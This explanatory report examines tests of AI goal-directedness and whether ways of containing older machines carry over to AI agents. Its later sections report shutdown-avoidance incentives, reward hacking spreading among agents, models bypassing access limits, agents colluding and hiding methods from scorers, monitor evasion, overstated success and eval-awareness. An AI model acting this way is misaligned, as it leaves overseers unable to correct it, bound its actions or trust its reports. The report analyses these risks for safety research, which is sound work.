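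Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's rule should also stop adapting if the mouse's choice has no effect on anything. This condition excludes objects that merely change with their surroundings, such as a steel bridge, which is longer in a warmer climate but would be just as long if its length had no effect on anything.

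### Thermostats, designers and frozen rules

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had altered to cool the room. But its designers would probably have made a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

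The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process passes the test because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally fails once it is frozen. A frozen pricing program may still respond to a rival's price cut, but the rule that determines its response no longer changes.

Self-tuning controllers fall between these cases, because whether they pass depends on which change the tester makes. The thermostat that learned to stop the boiler at 20.5°C would learn a lower switch-off point if the radiators held more heat, but it would fail, as an ordinary thermostat would, if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, the MIT rule can adjust to a modest change in the motor's gain, but it works only if a larger setting turns the motor further in the right direction. If someone reversed the motor, the rule would keep raising the setting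 and the error would grow.

A pricing program that is still learning passes tests of goal-directedness more easily, because its score for each price changes with the profit that price brings. But a Q-learning seller that has stopped exploring can miss chances to earn more. It would still switch if its usual price became less profitable, because that price's score would fall until another price had a higher one. But if customers became less sensitive to price, it would never try the higher price that would now earn more.

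### A recommender scored on predicted clicks

The test can also reveal that a system influences people in a goal-directed way even when its objective seems to rule this out. In a 2021 paper, Tom Everitt and four other researchers proposed a recommender that would choose content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than real clicks. Later changes in the user's opinions would not affect the score, so the system should have no incentive to change them.

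Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly fit such models to records of past users, who had also been influenced by what they saw.

Suppose a site shows each visitor two videos. In the records, half of the visitors click on a gardening video, whether it comes first or second. Only 40% click on the first angry political video they are shown, but 70% click on the second if they are shown two. A model fitted to these records predicts an average of 1.1 clicks per visitor for two angry videos, 1.0 for two gardening videos and 0.9 for one of each. The recommender therefore shows two angry videos.

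If the first angry video had not changed past users, only 40% would have clicked on the second. The model would have predicted 0.8 clicks for the angry pair, and the recommender would have chosen gardening. Its policy depends on how content changes people, so it passes the test for influencing users in a goal-directed way, although its score never includes a real click by the current user.

The original proposal was probably about a different kind of model, one that predicts what people would click with their original opinions. That model would give both angry videos 40%, and gardening would score higher. The two designs have the same diagram of who affects what, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing outside the agent's decisions adapts in this way.

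A system can also have a large influence without passing this test. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that optimised only for the next click still pushed users' preferences towards a single point. If a system has a hidden incentive to influence users, its influence would count as goal-directed only if training made the system respond to that incentive.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

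MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea of prediction and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random:

score = average of [ln(probability the goal gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of choices)]

The goal-based prediction allows for mistakes, at whatever rate fits the behaviour best. Suppose a second mouse can see the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives each correct move a probability of 0.8 and each mistake 0.2, so its average log probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score zero.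 Any system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

An ordinary thermostat should score very high on this measure. If it always heats below 20°C and never above, the goal of keeping the room near 20°C predicts every choice, and the thermostat scores 0.69 per decision. Reversing the heater wouldn't lower the score, because reliably working against a goal scores as high as reliably working towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark systems that work against a goal, and suggest that applying the measure after interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones.

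The score also depends on which goal the observer chooses to test. Any deterministic system can get the highest score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against its own text reveals little. A low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure whether a system uses the abilities it has:

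(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested how fully eight models used their abilities in spring 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights it could measure only roughly. Its score was the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieved. If random choice would give 14 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, a 16 cm tower would score two thirds. Most of the models fell short of full marks on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The measure is still useful because it distinguishes a system that lacks the ability to do a task from one that has the ability but doesn't use it.

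### When a capable agent must contain a model

Passing these tests does not require a system to predict the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents must nevertheless have learned to. Their theorem covers agents that accept many different goals, each made of up to n steps in order. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P that an action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

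√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An observer could estimate how slippery the ice is from the choices of a mouse that accepted such goals. The observer offers the mouse two tasks over 100 moves: end up where it intended at most r times, or more than r times. A capable mouse chooses the second task when r is small and the first when r is large. If it switches at about r = 75, then p, the probability that a move ends where the mouse intended, is about 0.75. For that value of p and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.06 if the mouse succeeds as often as the best possible agent, and at most about 0.09 if it succeeds half as often.

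A second theorem shows that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model. Their behaviour can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities. A recommender that optimises the next click may contain a click predictor, but only because its engineers built one in.

Richens and colleagues say their result shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption and extends the result to less general agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues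 mean only a good estimate of what each action leads to, which is still much more than the good regulator theorem requires.

### Five systems and four tests

The table applies four of these tests to systems from earlier sections and to a planning AI agent, meaning a language model that breaks a task into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. The tests are whether a goal or a mechanism better describes the system, how it scores on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues devised, whether it adapts when its actions have new effects, and whether the world-model theorem applies to it. A dagger marks entries that are this report's own reading. The others follow from what the papers say.

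| System | Goal or mechanism? | Score for a goal | Adapts to new effects? | World-model theorem applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed selling program | Mechanism† | Near zero for getting a good price† | No† | No† |
| Self-tuning controller | Either† | High for holding its target† | To some effects, often not to a reversed one† | No† |
| Retrained recommender | Goal, if nobody can read the model† | High for predicted clicks† | Yes, counting the refitting of its user model | No, if it aims only at the next click |
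| Pricing learner | Mechanism, if one can read its table† | Moderate for profit† | Yes while learning, no once frozen | No, because it has only one goal† |
| Planning AI agent | Goal† | High, if the observer picks the right goal† | Yes, if it can find out about the change† | Yes, if it does well on many multi-step goals |

The pricing learner gets only a moderate score because the sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested passed up profit, so an observer who assumed they maximised it would often predict the wrong price.

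The planning agent shows that a system can pass the adaptation test even when its weights, the numbers set in training, are frozen. If a booking site changes so that the "confirm" button cancels the booking, an agent that reads about this in the site's help pages can stop pressing the button without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about people, who are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

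### Disagreements and boundaries

The tests' results differ most for simple machines. Dennett treats a thermostat as a borderline case, MacDermott and colleagues give it the maximum score, and it fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. Miehling and colleagues extend that last test by also requiring that the system represent how actions lead to outcomes. They rate the thermostat as having no such representation and no adaptation. They credit a language model with only correlations between prompts and replies, a lower grade than they give a robotic gripper. That rating seems too low for language-model agents that try out actions with tools and observe the results.

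*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes by their internal workings. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their rules as a result of their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A self-tuning controller seems to fit the definition of Class III, yet Kagan and colleagues place a thermostat in Class I even if it adjusts its own threshold. This makes the boundary between the classes less clear than the definitions suggest.

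Observers disagree partly because they draw the system's boundary in different places. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on choices the observer makes first, including what counts as part of the system, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be said to have that as its "goal". Kenton and colleagues concede that the verdicts of their own test depend on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that a mouse looking for cheese can pass or fail that test, depending on whether the modeller labels the odds of finding the cheese as a feature of the environment's mechanism or as an ordinary event.

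Kagan and colleagues reject this view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts that agency depends on the observer's perspective and extends the point to tests that look inside a model, since an observer still has to decide what the model's internal states mean. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, are more hopeful about such tests. They found that a language model crossing a grid encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves broadly fitted the map. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish how an agent pursues its objectives.

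The results depend on where the system's boundary is drawn, but this matters less in practice than in theory because an operator usually has a particular question. An engineer who wants to know whether Tuesday's ranking model will change its rule before Wednesday should draw the boundary around that model, which fails the adaptation test. A regulator who wants to know whether the site will come to exploit its influence on users should include the retraining, and then the system may pass. Both verdicts can be correct. The selling program also passes if the boundary includes the fund company, whose staff could have rewritten it.

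### Adapting to consequences without modelling an operator

A system can pass the adaptation test without being strategic. The mouse adapts to ice without reasoning about another agent's plans, and the warehouse robot adapted to its operator in the same way when it learned to stay inside.

The world-model theorem is more relevant to strategy, because the world being modeled can include an operator. If a person shuts an agent down whenever it opens a certain file, the agent has to learn the probability of that response in order to do well on long tasks. A capable general agent could therefore contain a model of its operator even if nobody trained it to have one.

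The theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same, so it doesn't cover an operator who changes tactics after watching the agent. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent accounts for rare interventions. If an operator steps in 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps is about 1.4 percentage points. That is larger than the probability itself, so an agent that assumes the operator never intervenes would still be within the bound.

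## What these cases do and do not show about AI agents

The history of trading programs, self-tuning controllers, recommenders and pricing algorithms suggests a reassuring argument about AI agents:

1. These systems break some of the assumptions behind treating a machine as passive.
2. Ordinary engineering and regulation mostly contained them anyway.
3. AI agents differ from them only in degree.
4. Similar management will therefore contain AI agents.

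Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making this argument, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents a worldview and doesn't defend it step by step.

### How far the older systems broke the assumptions

The evidence that these systems broke the assumptions is strongest where someone can calculate how the system will behave, as with the motor controlled by the MIT rule and the two Amazon booksellers' programs. Both could pass sensible tests and still become unstable in use.

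One objection is that even the Tacoma Narrows Bridge broke an assumption, so engineers' record of coping with other machines that do so is little evidence about harder cases.

A more damaging objection is that the evidence is uneven. There are many real cases of feedback loops and badly matched parts, but few of machines that changed because someone corrected them. The robot that learned to stay indoors is a worked example, and the chatbot that got past a filter learned from simulated users. The real cases are fairly small, such as the fighter aircraft that responded less the harder its pilot pushed the stick. The historical record is therefore least useful for judging unanswered correction, the assumption that matters most if AI agents resist control.

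### Whether ordinary management contained them

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about containment with examples from older industries. Companies that ran steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early airlines competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. This ended when regulation made the companies bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, though they compare only four companies.

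The main weakness of this evidence is selection, because some failures are easier to document than others. The 2010 flash crash was over within the hour, left a record of every trade and led to an official inquiry. A recommender that gradually changed a country's tastes would leave no single event to investigate. Suppose 100 systems fail and people contain 50 of the failures. If investigators document 80% of the contained failures but only 20% of the others, the record will include 40 contained failures and 10 uncontained ones. Containment will then appear to work 80% of the time instead of 50%.

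Nobody knows the real percentages. Records also omit most successes, since a controller that retunes itself for twenty years without trouble produces no accident report. This omission makes failures look more common than they are, but it doesn't offset the error in the estimate of how often people contain them.

Containment has also been slow. Researchers were still working on drift in adaptive controllers nearly seventy years after the MIT rule, and US exchanges had to revise their single-stock circuit breakers twice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that society has had more than a century to develop transport safety standards, and that few people held manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car. Slow repair is tolerable if people can survive each failure and try again, as they could in all of these cases.

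### Continuity, and the test of persuasion

Miehling and colleagues provide the clearest support for the idea that AI agents differ only in degree. Their scale ranks systems by how they represent the results of their actions, from correlations, to knowing what an action would cause, to imagining what would have happened if the system had acted differently. A thermostat is at the bottom of the scale and a person at the top, with cars, robots and language models in between.

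A small step on such a scale can still have large consequences for an operator. It might take only minor engineering to turn an adaptive heating controller into a strategic one, which chooses settings based on how the tenant would respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend continuity differently, by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In their account, those who expect superintelligence doubt that this is possible, so they try to make powerful systems harmless through alignment.

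Their optimism rests partly on a prediction that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real tasks, because speed seldom matters and trained people already do many tasks nearly as well as chance allows. Persuasion is one of their two main examples. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they say control will be much easier if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

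Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI shifted opinions on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

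These results don't refute the prediction, which concerns persuasion against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted such tests in advance, because people often give to charity anyway. But the results do undermine the reasons behind the prediction, because champion debaters were evidently not close to the limit of persuasion and speed mattered a great deal. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

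That finding also offers some hope for control, since an operator can cap the speed and length of replies without understanding the model. The effects also faded, with a 12.9-point shift in opinion shrinking to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The fading is less reassuring where a system has to persuade someone only once, for instance to leave it running.

### A break when the system models its operator

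Other writers think the comparison with older machines fails once a system can model the people who might correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it would then stop pursuing the original one.

Suppose an agent with a shutdown button maximises one score if nobody presses the button and a different score if somebody does. If it expects 10 points in the first case and 4 in the second, it can gain 6 points by preventing the press, perhaps by hiding whatever would make the operator want to press. If the expected scores were reversed, it would gain by provoking a press. Designers can remove both incentives by adding a correction that makes the two expected scores equal, but the agent then has no reason to keep the button working.

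The robot in the warehouse also avoided interruption, but only after people had interrupted it. An agent that could predict its operator's actions might avoid interruption without ever having been interrupted, so its records would give people no warning. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers learned to control earlier machines from failures that people survived. They think humanity would not survive the first failure to control a sufficiently powerful AI. If they are right, people would not have the decades they had with boilers and stock exchanges to fix problems after failures.

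Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch. But in *Human Compatible* (2019) he also shows how a model of the operator could make a machine easier to correct. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Robbie proposes the booking and lets Harriet switch it off, she will stop it in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60%, the booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth

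0.6 × 30 = 18

In Russell's example, the robot Robbie does better by leaving Harriet in charge because she has information it lacks. The benefit disappears if Robbie is certain that the booking is good, and it shrinks if Harriet often makes mistakes. The example suggests that the danger of modelling an operator depends on whether the machine treats correction as information about what it should do or as an obstacle to a goal it already has.

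### Risk that comes from interactions

Other researchers think that much of the danger comes from how systems interact and that making each system safe won't remove it. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch imagines companies that gradually automate their management and trade more and more with one another, until they use up resources that people need to live. Replacing one company with a better-behaved one wouldn't help, because competition would reward the replacement for behaving the same way.

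*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goals fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in ways that harm others.

All of this can happen even when no part of the system is clever. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) illustrates this with a dinner party. The host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food on the plate, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until someone explained the problem. It also gives a hypothetical example in which several electricity companies' programs each find the hour of the night with the lowest demand and switch on their customers' appliances then, which overloads the grid.

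The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so 50 systems have 1,225 pairs and 100 have 4,950. Chiodo and Müller want to use registers and licences to limit the number of systems. Many pairs never interact, however, and a single bad pair can be enough to cause harm.

The Amazon booksellers and the flash crash fit this view better than they fit the others. But they also show that the individual parts matter, since bordeebook could have stopped the price climb by cutting its markup.

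### What happened with AI agents in 2026

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This closely resembles the older feedback loops. The models' weights stayed the same, the cheating could spread without the agents having to model any operator, and tests of single agents would mostly have missed it. The outcome again depended partly on the individual agents, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Unlike trading programs, which respond to prices and volumes, these agents read the word "accepted" and often gave it as their reason for copying the cheat.

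Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, for example to reach data that required a payment or an access token. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. The closest older case is Cursor's coding model and its invalid tool calls. That model needed retraining to find the loophole, while an agent can look for another route within a single task. Still, an agent can get around an obstacle without predicting what an operator will do, just as the mouse on ice didn't have to predict what the experimenter would do.

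The older cases are a much poorer guide to the incident described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other during a security evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined an attack on another company. Many agents also tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers, because they expected the automatic scorer to check.

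According to METR, OpenAI had apparently never built that check. The agents had inferred it from a published paper about the evaluation. Penalties from the check therefore can't explain the agents' behavior in the way that past shutdowns explain why the warehouse robot stayed inside. The agents seem to have acted on a prediction of how they would be judged, which makes them strategic, at least towards the scorer.

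It is less clear whether the agents were also strategic towards people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, says in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026). The evidence is limited because it includes the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators relied heavily on unreliable AI tools to read it.

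The incident also supports the view that risk comes from interactions, because the agents together did things that none could have done alone. Miehling and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a group of fairly simple agents can have a kind of collective agency. If so, an operator could face a strategic group whose members would not seem strategic when tested individually.

Milder problems also occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe overstatement of success about as often.

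### Which tools carry over

Similar management could contain AI agents even if some of the older tools failed, as long as enough of the others still worked. Bounds look the most robust, because a limit on what an agent can reach doesn't depend on what it expects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, a model can't submit a form on a real website, whatever it is planning.

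The hard part is making sure the bound exists. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company found no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

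Pausing can also work on AI agents. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended. A restart can also remove some of what an agent has picked up. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In this respect, an agent with fixed weights may be easier to manage than a pricing program that has stored unwanted behavior in its table.

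A pause works only if it comes in time. Chiodo and Müller warn that people may react too slowly, may be unable to see the problem, or may adjust to it even while it harms them. Exchanges dealt with the first difficulty by making halts automatic, which they could do because a falling price can be measured. It is harder to find a measure for detecting when a group of agents has begun to cooperate against the rules.

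Correcting agents one at a time is less dependable, because a correction can show other agents what to copy. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, nearly always one marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Removing rejected work from the shared record might work better still, since other agents could not copy it.

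Tests before release depend much more on the system not anticipating them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved better in the real situations, which is reassuring in one way. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. Unlike the results of testing a bridge, a model's test results therefore depend partly on what the model thinks the test is for.

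Staged release has the same weakness. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one case in 100 trial sessions is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the trial as it will after full release. If it behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, 100,000 sessions will reveal no more than 100 sessions would. Staged release can also miss behaviour that spreads only when many agents share their work.

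Developers have begun to inspect models' internals, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed for dealing with deceptive systems. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators did this. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an operator knows that many of the test results need adjusting, but not by how much.
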